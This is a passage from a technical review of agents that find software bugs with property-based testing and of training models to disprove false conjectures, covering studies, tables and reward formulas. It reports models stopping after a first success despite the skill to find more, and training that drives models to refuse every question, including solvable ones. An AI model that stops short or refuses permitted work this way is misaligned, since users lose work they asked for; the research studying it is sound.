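Maaz and colleagues ran their agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages. They picked 30 by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent examined 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, which cost $5.56 each on average.

To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers had Opus 4.1 score them all, set aside the lowest-scoring fifth, and sampled 50 of the rest. Two of the researchers judged each one independently and then resolved their disagreements. They concluded that 56% described real bugs and that 32% were real and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With only 50 reports, the true share of real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At $5.56 per report, the 56% and 32% rates imply a cost of about $9.93 per valid bug and about $17 per bug worth reporting.

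The two judges' agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the 56% less certain than the sampling error suggests. Since two people who knew the project well often disagreed about whether a program was faulty, we shouldn't expect an agent to get this right every time.

Reviewing the reports a second time helped considerably. Maaz and colleagues used what they had learned to write a better scoring guide, and had Opus 4.1 apply it to all 984 reports. Of the 21 that received full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending to maintainers. The researchers picked five interesting bugs from the whole set and reported them to maintainers, who merged three patches and rejected the Easter report.

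The $9.93 cost doesn't include people's time. For a later round of reports, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious ones. The review took an average of an hour per bug, and an hour of expert work costs far more than the agent's search. They dropped any report that one of the three experts was unsure about.

### Compilers, databases and other programs

Python libraries are fairly easy to test because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues gave the same agent, now running Claude Opus 5, ten programs from five fields: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and the engines that run language models. For three of the fields, the agent had to write inputs in the program's own language, such as database queries or C++ code. For each of these three, the researchers supplied a small piece of software that took about half an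 hour to write and that started the program and returned its output. The agent did all the other work.

They filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four were duplicates of reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended, which at least confirms that those bugs were real. By October 2026, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23 of those 65. They had rejected three and not yet answered the other 68. Each of the ten programs had at least one confirmed bug.

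The low rejection rate, three in 180, reflects the work of both the agent and its human reviewers. A language model had already discarded the false alarms it recognised, and the researchers had then read and reproduced every bug before filing it. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 44% of invalid reports in the earlier sample.

Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes or similar failures. The rest were wrong answers, which only a stated property would expose. In ArangoDB, a database, replacing some text inside an empty string should leave it empty, but the program returned a null value and a warning. Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent with fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on many unusual inputs and mostly look for crashes. On two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. A developer mainly concerned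 about crashes is probably better off with a specialised fuzzer where one exists.

Some properties are hard to test because the program doesn't show what it is doing. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs at set times, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a line. The agent tested this indirectly by filling the file with 1,000 settings, the maximum cronie allows, and then adding the line it was testing. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting. This is ingenious, but it required the agent to have information about a limit unrelated to the property.

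### Planted bugs and two prompts

An agent's bug reports on real software can show how often it is right, but not how many bugs it missed. To measure missed bugs, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, arranged into 100 problems. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests didn't detect and that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. The model is given the faulty library and its documentation, and it gets credit for a bug if a test it writes fails on the faulty version and passes when only that bug is fixed.

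Each model worked under two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library, and didn't mention property-based testing. The testing prompt told the model to use Hypothesis, explained some common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests that each covered a documented rule. The table shows the average share of planted bugs that six of the nine models found.

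| Model | Open-ended prompt | Testing prompt | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

With the testing prompt, scores ranged from Grok's 42% to Sonnet's 83%. Shukla and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the same problems with two other testing prompts, and it found 88% and 85% of the bugs.

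The result for Opus 4.8 is the most informative about habit. Under the open-ended prompt, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but found every bug in only 12%. It typically stopped after writing two tests, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote eight. The libraries and bugs were the same under both prompts, so Opus 4.8 evidently had the skill to find about twice as many bugs as it did by default.

Opus 4.8 arguably did what it was told, since the prompt asked for a failing test and it supplied one. But users rarely say how thorough they want a search to be, so taking the prompt this literally limits what a developer can expect from the model. The experiment also measures a narrower habit than the one Petrov and colleagues tested with false theorems, because both prompts asked the model to find something wrong. It shows whether a model keeps looking after its first success, but provides little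 evidence about whether it would start looking unasked.

Jing and colleagues then tested which parts of the testing prompt mattered. They wrote a shorter version that still required Hypothesis and told the model to cover the whole specification, but left out the explanation of properties, the target of five tests and the template. Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% with the open-ended prompt, 80.8% with the shorter one and 81.0% with the full one. It needed the instruction to test everything, but the added guidance on how to do so made no measurable difference. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 53.5%, 71.3% and 78.0%, so it benefited from the guidance as well. One sentence in the prompt may be enough for a model like Opus 4.8, while a weaker model also needs to be taught how to test.

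The shorter prompt changed both the instructions and the available tools, because Hypothesis was installed only when the prompt called for it. The gain for Opus 4.8 could in principle have come from the tool, but Jing and colleagues think the instruction to cover the specification is the more likely cause, because the model's main failing was stopping early. No model installed Hypothesis under the open-ended prompt, although all of them could have.

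Property-based tests and ordinary example tests each catch bugs that the other misses. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty programs. Each kind detected 11 of the bugs, and together they detected 13. The sample is tiny, but Jing and colleagues also found only partial overlap between the bugs that Sonnet 4.6 found under its two prompts.

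### Using counterexamples to repair programs

A counterexample is also useful to the model that wrote the faulty program. In *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a program and a second, the tester, tries to break it. The tester reads the problem description, proposes five properties a correct program should satisfy, and generates 64 inputs. If the program violates a property, the system sends the first model the input, the wrong output and the property, and asks for a corrected version. This can happen up to five times.

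The tester's properties may be wrong, so the system first checks them against the example answers that come with the problem. Suppose the task is to sort a list and the tester proposes that the output never contains the same number twice. The system would discard that property if an example showed [3, 1, 3] sorted into [1, 3, 3].

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% at the first attempt and 75.5% with this system. Having the model debug its own work reached 72.8%. The tester doesn't have to be as strong as the programmer. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 64.4% of the problems without testing, 74.9% when the weaker Qwen2.5 tested its programs, and 76.5% when it tested them itself. He et al. attribute this to checking being easier than solving. On 34 hard problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote a correct program for 32.4% but gave a correct verdict on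 76.5%.

The form of the feedback mattered too. On hard problems, telling the model that its output didn't match the expected one raised its success rate from 28.1% to 32.0%, while describing the same failure as the violation of a general rule raised it to 36.2%. Shrinking counterexamples, a technique programmers invented for human readers, apparently helps language models as well. On easy problems, the shortest failing input improved the average result by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1.

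False refutations seem to have been rare. In one experiment, He and colleagues inserted the property checks into the programs before any repairs. About half of the wrong answers then showed up as explicit violations. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, and it would have fallen if the checks had often flagged correct programs. But most real software doesn't come with example answers to filter the properties, so false alarms are likely to be more common there.

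### Who should decide when to search

A developer who gives a model a counterexample finder can let the model choose when to use it, or have the surrounding system run it on every claim. Leaving the choice to the model saves computation on claims that are obviously true or impossible to test, but it works only if the model habitually checks its claims.

Models differ widely in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models repairing 500 real faults in Python projects, with a prompt that recommended testing but left the details to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of the faults and Kimi K2 Thinking for 97.6%, yet GPT-5.2 repaired more of them, 71.8% compared with 63.4%.

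Changing the prompt made little difference to how many faults the models repaired. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so almost every time and used 20% more output tokens, but repaired the same number of faults. When they told Kimi K2 not to write tests, it used about half as many input tokens and repaired 13 fewer faults, a drop that could be due to chance.

Most of these tests were hardly attempts at disproof, so the result is weaker evidence against making models test more than it appears. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote about 20 lines per task that printed a value and only five that checked one. When the models did check something, they usually checked that one input gave one expected output. The experiment suggests that requiring a test file helps little, but it does not show what would happen if a system required a serious search for a counterexample.

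Making such a search available may not be enough either. Shukla and colleagues installed an optional add-on with advice on property-based testing and suggested in the prompt that the agent consult it. The agent never opened the add-on, but it still wrote property-based tests because the prompt required them.

The case for automatic checking rests partly on Isabelle, where it has worked for years, and partly on systems like the one He and colleagues built, which tests every program whether or not the model expresses doubt. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a working company. The system runs overnight on code changes that another program has flagged as risky, and looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. One version asks a language model how the change might have gone wrong, creates programs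 with those faults, and writes tests to detect them. This version found a difference in behavior for 7.9% of changes, compared with at most 3.6% for tests written without looking at the change.

The programmer may have intended a difference in behavior, so the system also has to triage the differences it finds. Automatic assessors cut the number of cases people had to review by about 70%. The researchers then contacted engineers about 41 changes. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were unconfirmed or false alarms, though engineers said they could dismiss one in a few minutes.

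Rerunning a project's existing tests is an easier form of automatic checking, but it misses too much. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests execute only 27.0% of the lines that agents change in Python projects. For nearly two thirds of the proposed changes, they execute none of the changed lines. Checking the new code therefore requires writing new properties for it.

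None of these studies uses the same model and tool to compare letting the model decide when to search with having the system decide, so none directly measures which is better. The evidence still favours having the system decide when to search and the model decide what to search for. Left to themselves, some capable models almost never write tests and others stop at the first bug, but the same models write good properties when told to. How often the system should start a search depends on how much time and money the search takes. Isabelle's two-second searches are short enough to run on every theorem. For an ordinary Python module, an agent has to work out the properties first, which took Maaz and colleagues about nine minutes and $6 per module. A developer may therefore prefer to follow Meta and start with the changes that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

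## Building training sets that contain false conjectures

A system that runs a counterexample finder on every claim can work even if the model never tries to disprove one. Training the model itself to look for counterexamples requires some false statements, because true statements have no counterexamples to find. Textbooks and competitions supply few false statements. A former Olympiad medallist had to revise the 504 false theorems in BrokenMath, and training runs often use tens or hundreds of thousands of problems. Researchers therefore use programs and language models to generate false statements, and then have to establish that each one is false.

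### Deleting an assumption

The simplest method is assumption dropping, which deletes one assumption from a true theorem. For example, "if n is prime and n > 2, then n is odd" becomes false if either assumption is dropped: 2 is a counterexample without "n > 2", and 4 is a counterexample without "n is prime". A program can do this mechanically to any theorem in a formal library, because each assumption is written separately.

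Dropping an assumption from a theorem often produces a false statement, but not always. "If n is divisible by 4 and n is even, then n² is divisible by 4" remains true without "n is even", since every number divisible by 4 is even. It also remains true without "n is divisible by 4", since the square of any even number is a multiple of 4. A statement produced this way is therefore only a candidate false conjecture until someone verifies a counterexample. A developer who labelled all such statements false would train the model to reject some true ones.

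Dropping assumptions usefully imitates a mistake that Bulwahn reported Isabelle users make. Imitating their typing errors would require other changes, such as altering a sign or a constant. A model trained only on dropped assumptions might learn to check for little besides missing assumptions.

### Learning to Disprove

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 321,929 theorems written in Lean and dropped assumptions to get 575,039 candidates, about 1.8 per theorem. They kept 3,000 candidates for validation and trained two models on the rest. Qwen3-8B proposes a witness in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B uses that witness to write a Lean proof that the candidate is false.

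Suppose the original theorem is "for every x, if A and B, then C". Dropping B leaves "for every x, if A, then C". To refute this, the second model must prove that there is an x for which A is true and C is false. In the example about primes, a Lean proof would supply the number 2 and show that it is prime and not odd. If either part fails, Lean rejects the proof, so a proposed counterexample that violates a remaining assumption earns no credit.

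One of the original theorems concerns a sequence of integers in which x(n) = x(n − 1) − x(n − 2) + x(n − 3) − x(n − 4). It assumes that x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375, which makes x(14) equal to x(13) + 103. The theorem is that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Dropping the assumption about x(13) makes the statement false. A counterexample is any sequence that follows the rule with the three given values and x(14) = 523. Li and colleagues construct one that repeats every ten terms.

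The task is easy to misstate. An earlier draft of the paper printed this one with x(14) ≠ 523 instead of x(14) = 523, and labelled a model's answer with x(14) = 0 as correct. That sequence agrees with the conjecture, so it is not a counterexample.

#### The auxiliary reward

Li and colleagues added partial credit so that the models could learn even when no attempt succeeds. This credit relies on the fact that when an assumption is deleted from a true theorem, any counterexample to the resulting statement must violate that assumption. Suppose the theorem says that A and B together imply C, and B is deleted. A counterexample x then satisfies A and violates C. If x also satisfied B, it would be a counterexample to the original theorem, which is impossible because that theorem is true. So x must violate B. For example, deleting "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" allows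 the counterexample 2, which is not greater than 2. Deleting "prime" instead allows the counterexample 4, which is not prime.

The auxiliary task is to prove that some x violates the dropped assumption. In the sequence example, that means finding a sequence with x(13) = 420. This is much easier than the main task, so the models can earn some reward before they can complete a full disproof. But it is also a weak test, because a sequence in which every term is 420 passes without following the rule. The researchers set the coefficient that balances the two rewards at 0.8, where 1.0 would mean using the main reward alone.

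With the auxiliary reward, the trained models refuted about 49% of the validation candidates in one attempt, compared with 43% without it. With nine attempts the figures were 54% and 47%. Some of the remaining candidates may be true, so the models may have missed fewer than half of the counterexamples in one attempt.

The main benchmark consists of 1,058 statements from CounterMath that another model translated into Lean. The trained models solved 222 in one attempt, and the best existing model, an untrained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 working alone, solved 127. Li and colleagues report counts instead of percentages because some of the translations are faulty, so nobody knows how many of the 1,058 have a solution.

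The trained models were also tested on errors a machine made by accident. Out of 3,000 mistranslated theorems, they disproved 174, compared with 111 for the best existing model. Out of 3,000 statements from a prover's reasoning steps, they disproved 213, compared with 144. These tests are closer to what a model would face when checking its own work, but the trained models disproved only 6% to 7% of the statements.

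#### Which model improved

Comparing the trained models with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alone overstates the effect of training, because adding a second model to propose witnesses helps even without it. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of trained and untrained models, with one attempt per problem:

| Model that proposes the witness | Model that writes the proof | Validation candidates refuted | Main benchmark solved |
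|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained | Untrained | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Untrained | Trained | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Trained | Trained | 49.8% | 20.9% |

The untrained pair solved 14.1% of the main benchmark, or about 149 problems. Training raised that to 222, which is still a substantial gain.

Training only the model that writes the proofs raised the validation score by 21 percentage points, while training only the proposer raised it by less than five. So the system mostly got better at completing formal disproofs, and the proposer improved comparatively little at finding witnesses.

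One likely reason is that the proof writer often ignores the proposed witness. Training can then reward a bad proposal because the proof writer disproved the statement with its own witness, or fail to reward a good one because the proof writer couldn't finish the proof. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this made the rewards inaccurate, and expect larger models to better follow the instruction to use the proposed witness. A stricter design would translate the witness into Lean and insert it into the statement, so the proof writer has to use it.

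Much of the training set was also redundant. The models stopped improving after training on about half of the data, perhaps because many candidates resemble each other. The sequence theorem, for instance, is one of many intermediate steps that a program extracted from proofs of competition problems.

The training also does little to build a habit of looking for counterexamples, because every prompt tells the proposer to "find a concrete example", so it never has to decide whether the statement is true.

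### Attempting the statement and its negation

Mistranslated problems are another source of false statements. Developers of theorem provers need far more Lean problems than people have written, so they have models translate problems from ordinary language, often incorrectly. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, report that when people checked a sample from a widely available collection of machine-translated Lean problems, more than 80% of the unsolved problems in the sample were mistranslations.

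Nobody knows in advance which translated statements are true, so a prover can try to prove both a statement and its negation. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, did this with 712,073 statements selected from translations of about 870,000 competition and school problems. At least 20% of the selected statements were still incorrect, and a prover that worked only on the original statements would have used all its attempts on each false one. Xin and colleagues searched for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded. They then trained the model on all the proofs it had found, including proofs of negations, and repeated the process with the improved model.

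The exact form of the negation matters. Xin and colleagues describe the second search as an attempt to prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. Taken literally, this means they would have to prove more than a disproof requires. For example, the claim that every prime is odd is false because 2 is an even prime, so the first search can't succeed. The second search can't succeed either, because it would have to prove that no prime is odd, and 3 is an odd prime. Under the formulation that Li and colleagues use, the second search would only have to prove that some number is prime and not odd, and 2 is an example. Xin and colleagues' formulation works when a translation is wrong in every case, for example because it states the wrong final answer.

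Some translations also have assumptions that contradict each other. If a statement begins "if n is both even and odd", no number satisfies the assumptions, so the statement has no counterexample, and a prover can prove any conclusion and its opposite. One problem in the DeepSeek data gave a number D as the determinant of a matrix containing three non-zero numbers a, b and c. The translation assumed that the determinant equals D for every choice of a, b and c. But the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three are 1 and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. Xin and colleagues had the model try to derive a contradiction from each statement's assumptions alone, and discarded the statement if the model succeeded.

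#### False steps in a model's own proofs

Lin and colleagues also draw statements from the model's own failed proofs, which makes their method especially relevant to models that need to check their own claims. When the Goedel prover fails to prove a difficult theorem, a Lean command extracts the steps it left unproved, and these become new training problems. A failed proof may depend on a false step, so the researchers also add the negation of each extracted step.

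A language model supplies more statements by writing easier versions of problems that the prover can't solve and harder versions of those it can. Another language model discards the trivial ones and judges whether the rest are correct. If it judges a statement incorrect, the negation goes into the training set. Misjudging a true statement does little harm, because its negation has no proof, so Lean will never accept one and the model will never learn from it. The main drawback is that some valid problems are lost.

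AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, used disproof on a larger scale. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind translated about one million problems into Lean and trained AlphaProof by "proving or disproving millions of problems" in the weeks before the Olympiad. Every verified proof or disproof strengthened the model for later problems. When a problem requires an answer, AlphaProof generates candidate answers and tries to prove or disprove each one.

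*Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes a prover that can switch to proving a goal's negation whenever that goal is the only one remaining. The search program sets how much effort to spend on the disproof and can abandon that line of argument if the disproof succeeds. Harmonic also uses disproved goals to train the part of the model that estimates which goals are worth pursuing. However, that training data also includes goals that were still unproved after a lot of effort, so the model may learn to treat difficult goals as false.

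There is little direct evidence of how much training on negations helps. Xin and colleagues measured the effects of more data, better filtering and repeated rounds of training, but they didn't compare models trained with and without the negations. They attempted negations to save computation.

These systems also train a model's ability to disprove claims more than its habit of trying to. In the DeepSeek and Goedel systems, a surrounding program assigns the negation as a separate task, and the model trains on completed proofs. It doesn't see examples in which someone asks for a proof of a false statement and the right response is to point out the error. Aristotle comes closer to training the habit, because it has to choose between proof and disproof as it works.

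### The hallucination tax

Training on unanswerable problems requires the model to notice a flaw that the prompt doesn't point out. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the effect of leaving such problems out of the training set. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions in one set of school mathematics problems. After training on solvable problems, it declined only 8%, a drop that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax.

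OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering problems from mathematics competitions. It could delete necessary information or make it vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something missing from the problem, or remove the question. It could leave a problem unchanged if no subtle alteration was possible, which avoided obvious flaws such as a clock showing 25:15.

In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The only solution is a list from 1 to 69 with 7 erased. The altered version doesn't say where the list starts. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits a list from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits the list from 1 to 69, so the altered problem has no single answer. These two lists are in effect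 a counterexample to the claim that the given information determines the erased number.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 alterations and judged 87% of o3-mini's to be correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. So about one in eight of the supposedly unanswerable training problems probably had an answer or an obvious defect. If a problem had an answer, training would reward the model for declining to give it.

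#### Training with 10% unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues replaced some of the roughly 40,000 training problems with unanswerable versions. They added a line to every problem telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

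| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to decline most of the unanswerable problems, usually losing a few points of accuracy. Accuracy fell more on AMC 2023, though this set of competition problems has only 40 questions. The smallest model lost ten points there and barely improved at declining unanswerable problems.

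The effect extended beyond mathematics to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these questions, up from 9% before training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%. The accuracy figures for mathematics put an upper limit on how often the models declined problems they would otherwise have solved, but they don't separate unnecessary refusals from wrong answers.

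Saying "I don't know" is also less informative than a disproof. A model that gives this answer to an unanswerable problem gets full credit whether it found two lists that fit the description or got stuck. A better training example for attempted disproof would require the model to give the two lists.

### Choosing the mixture

A developer who combines true and false items must choose what share should be false. Shi and colleagues tried training sets with 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% unanswerable problems. One percent had little effect. Ten percent was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to decline about 80% of unanswerable problems on average, and 30% raised this to about 95%. At 50% there was no further gain, and the model's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when it trained on no unanswerable problems. The smallest model needed 30% before it learned to decline at all, and at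 that share it lost hardly any accuracy.

Their reward helps to explain why a large share of unanswerable problems is harmful. If a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, and a fraction p of them are, always declining earns p on average, while answering earns (1 − p) times the model's chance of solving a solvable problem. When the share is 10%, the model does better by declining any problem that it would have less than an 11% chance of solving if it were solvable. This threshold rises to 43% when the share is 30%, and at 50% the model does best by declining everything. Real models can detect some of the flaws, so they don't decline this indiscriminately, but the incentive to decline grows with the share. At the extreme, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that imitating only counterexamples made a model unable to recognise true theorems reliably.

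None of this shows that 10% is the right share of false conjectures. A program can check a counterexample, which makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by calling everything false. A training set with checked counterexamples could therefore probably contain more false items. The right share may also depend on the size of the model, as it did for Shi and colleagues. A developer should try several shares and measure performance on true and false statements separately.

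The difficulty of the items also matters. In reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues used only problems that the model solved in some, but no more than 75%, of its attempts. The same rule would probably remove many of the redundant candidates in the data that Li and colleagues used. For false conjectures, though, a developer needs to measure difficulty both with and without a request for a counterexample, because an item that seems too easy when the prompt asks for one could still help train the habit of looking for one unprompted.

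False items should also look like true ones. If a language model writes all the false statements and people write all the true ones, a model in training might learn to tell them apart by style. Dropping assumptions helps avoid this, because the developer can include each theorem both with and without one of its assumptions, and the model has to work out whether that assumption matters. The developer should also include theorems that a prover has confirmed remain true without a redundant assumption, so that the model doesn't learn that the shorter version is always false.

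The last choice is whether to warn the model that something might be wrong with the problem. Li and colleagues always tell the proposer to find an example, which suits a model that lacks the skill. Shi and colleagues include the same line about not knowing with both solvable and unanswerable problems, so the model has to work out which kind it has. But the line still reminds the model that it can decline, and their tests used the same form of answer, so they don't show what the model would do without the reminder. To train the habit, at least some prompts should ask for a proof or an answer with no hint that anything might be wrong. If the model then almost never finds the flaw, a developer could use the method Jhaveri and colleagues used for the number game, which is to collect good responses with a warning in the prompt, then remove the warning before training on them.

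## Designing rewards for disproof and abstention

Once a training set contains both true and false statements, the developer has to decide how much to reward each kind of response. Without a penalty for wrong counterexamples, training doesn't discourage the model from offering them, but if the penalty is very large, the model may learn never to offer a counterexample.

### How sure a model should be

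Suppose a valid counterexample earns 1, an invalid one costs c, and abstention earns 0. If the model's witness has probability p of being valid, offering it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. That is better than abstaining when

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 0.25, the model should offer any witness that has more than a 20% chance of being valid. With c = 1, the threshold rises to 50%. With no penalty, the model should offer any witness that has a nonzero chance of being valid.

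A developer can also choose how confident a model should be before it answers, then calculate the penalty for wrong answers from that. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues in which the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), where t is the required confidence. A model that should answer only when it is 90% sure therefore needs a penalty of 9. In practice, developers often use a penalty of 1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that TruthRL, which trains models to abstain on ordinary questions, uses that value.

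The model applies this threshold after searching, when it decides whether to submit a witness. A model that can run code can often check its witness first, so p is close to 0 or 1 and the exact penalty hardly matters. The penalty matters much more when the model has to judge the witness by reasoning alone.

The penalty also matters early in training, when the model is bad at the task. If half of the claims are false and the model can refute 40% of those, a policy of offering a witness for every claim succeeds 20% of the time. With a penalty of c = 0.25, that policy earns an average reward of zero. With c = 1, it averages −0.6 per claim, and a model that can't yet tell which witnesses are good would do better by giving up on every claim.

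The reward for abstention can vary by item, because the developer usually knows which statements are false. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalises a model for refusing a solvable problem. On an unanswerable one, the model receives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. For disproof, the explanation would be the counterexample. *TIAR* (2026) instead bases the reward for abstention on how often the model's own attempts succeed, from +1 when they all fail to −1 when they all succeed. That makes sense for factual questions but would suit false conjectures badly, because the model would receive the highest reward for abstaining on the ones it hasn't yet learned to refute.

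### When training misses the threshold

The formula describes what a rational agent would do with a given reward. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model in training can instead end up refusing every question.

This can happen when attempting everything loses points on average. A model that is right 30% of the time with c = 1 averages −0.4, and the quickest way to raise that average is to abstain more often on every question, including those it could have answered. As attempts become rare, training provides less information about which ones would have succeeded. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.4 towards 0, which looks like progress on the training curve. Within ten training steps in their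 experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

Many training programs also subtract the group's average from each score and then divide by the spread of scores within the group, which can cancel the penalty the developer chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one offers a wrong witness. After the division, the wrong witness counts as about −2.65 whether the penalty was 0.25 or 4. A right witness in its place would count as about +2.65. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and a developer who wanted a threshold of 20% gets one of 50%. Leaving out the division avoids this.

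Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence, which the developer scores for accuracy. The developer applies the threshold afterwards. A model trained this way on conjectures would always give its best witness and its estimated probability that the witness is valid.

Simply telling the model the penalty for a mistake seems to work less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which one model trained to handle many stated penalties responded only weakly to them, while models trained for one penalty each did better. A developer who needs different thresholds for different uses may therefore need either separate models or the confidence reports.

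### Counterexamples that a Python program can check

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, by Omar Zouak and colleagues, contains the most detailed comparison of rewards for disproof. Like Li and colleagues in *Learning to Disprove*, they made false conjectures by dropping assumptions, but they checked counterexamples with short Python programs instead of Lean proofs.

Dropping one assumption at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, mostly in algebra and number theory, gave 18,262 candidates. A candidate was kept only if Gemini 3.1 Pro judged it sensible, wrote a checker for it, and found a counterexample that the checker accepted. This left 4,707 false conjectures. Each checker takes a proposed counterexample and returns separate results for whether it meets each remaining assumption and whether it violates the conclusion. The model being trained answers with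 one line of Python, such as a number, a matrix or a pair of groups, or with the word NONE if it has no counterexample to offer. A check takes about an eighth of a second.

One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions by hand and agreed with 173. In one of the other four, the conjecture was still true without its assumption, so the model's answer of NONE was correct, but the system marked it wrong.

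Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning on another 3,506 conjectures. They compared a "dense" reward, which included partial credit (for example, for a witness that met some of the assumptions), with a "sparse" reward, which was meant to depend only on the outcome. They tested the models on 201 new false conjectures and 347 true theorems. The table gives averages over four training runs.

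| | Original model | After imitation | Then reinforcement with partial credit | Then reinforcement with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False conjectures refuted | 30% | 34% | 49% | 46% |
| True theorems recognised, same prompt as in training | 27% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| True theorems recognised, asked "true or false?" | 36% | 16% | 71% | 75% |

After imitation, the model refuted barely more conjectures than before, and under the training prompt it recognised no true theorems in any of the four runs. It had learned to produce plausible counterexamples without learning to check that they were valid. For example, one of the theorems says, roughly, that if continuous functions converge in a suitable way, their limit is also continuous. The model offered the functions xⁿ between 0 and 1 as a counterexample. Their limit jumps at 1, a textbook case of a discontinuous limit, but they don't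 converge in the way the theorem requires.

The model's score on the school problems in GSM8K only fell from 83% to 82%, so it had not become worse at mathematics in general. The collapse also occurred with a second model, Gemma-3-4B, which went from recognising 49% of true theorems to 1% when asked directly.

### What the two rewards actually pay

Both rewards raised the share of refuted conjectures by a similar amount, but the model trained with the sparse reward recognised twice as many true theorems under the training prompt. Zouak and colleagues attribute this to partial credit. Their published formula makes it possible to check that explanation. The figures below assume a correctly formatted answer.

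| Response to a false conjecture | With partial credit | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Violates the conclusion but meets only one of two assumptions | 0.875 | 1 |
| Meets every assumption, but the conclusion holds | 0.35 | 0 |
| Meets no assumption, and the conclusion holds | 0.10 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |
| Python can't evaluate it | −0.90 | −1 |

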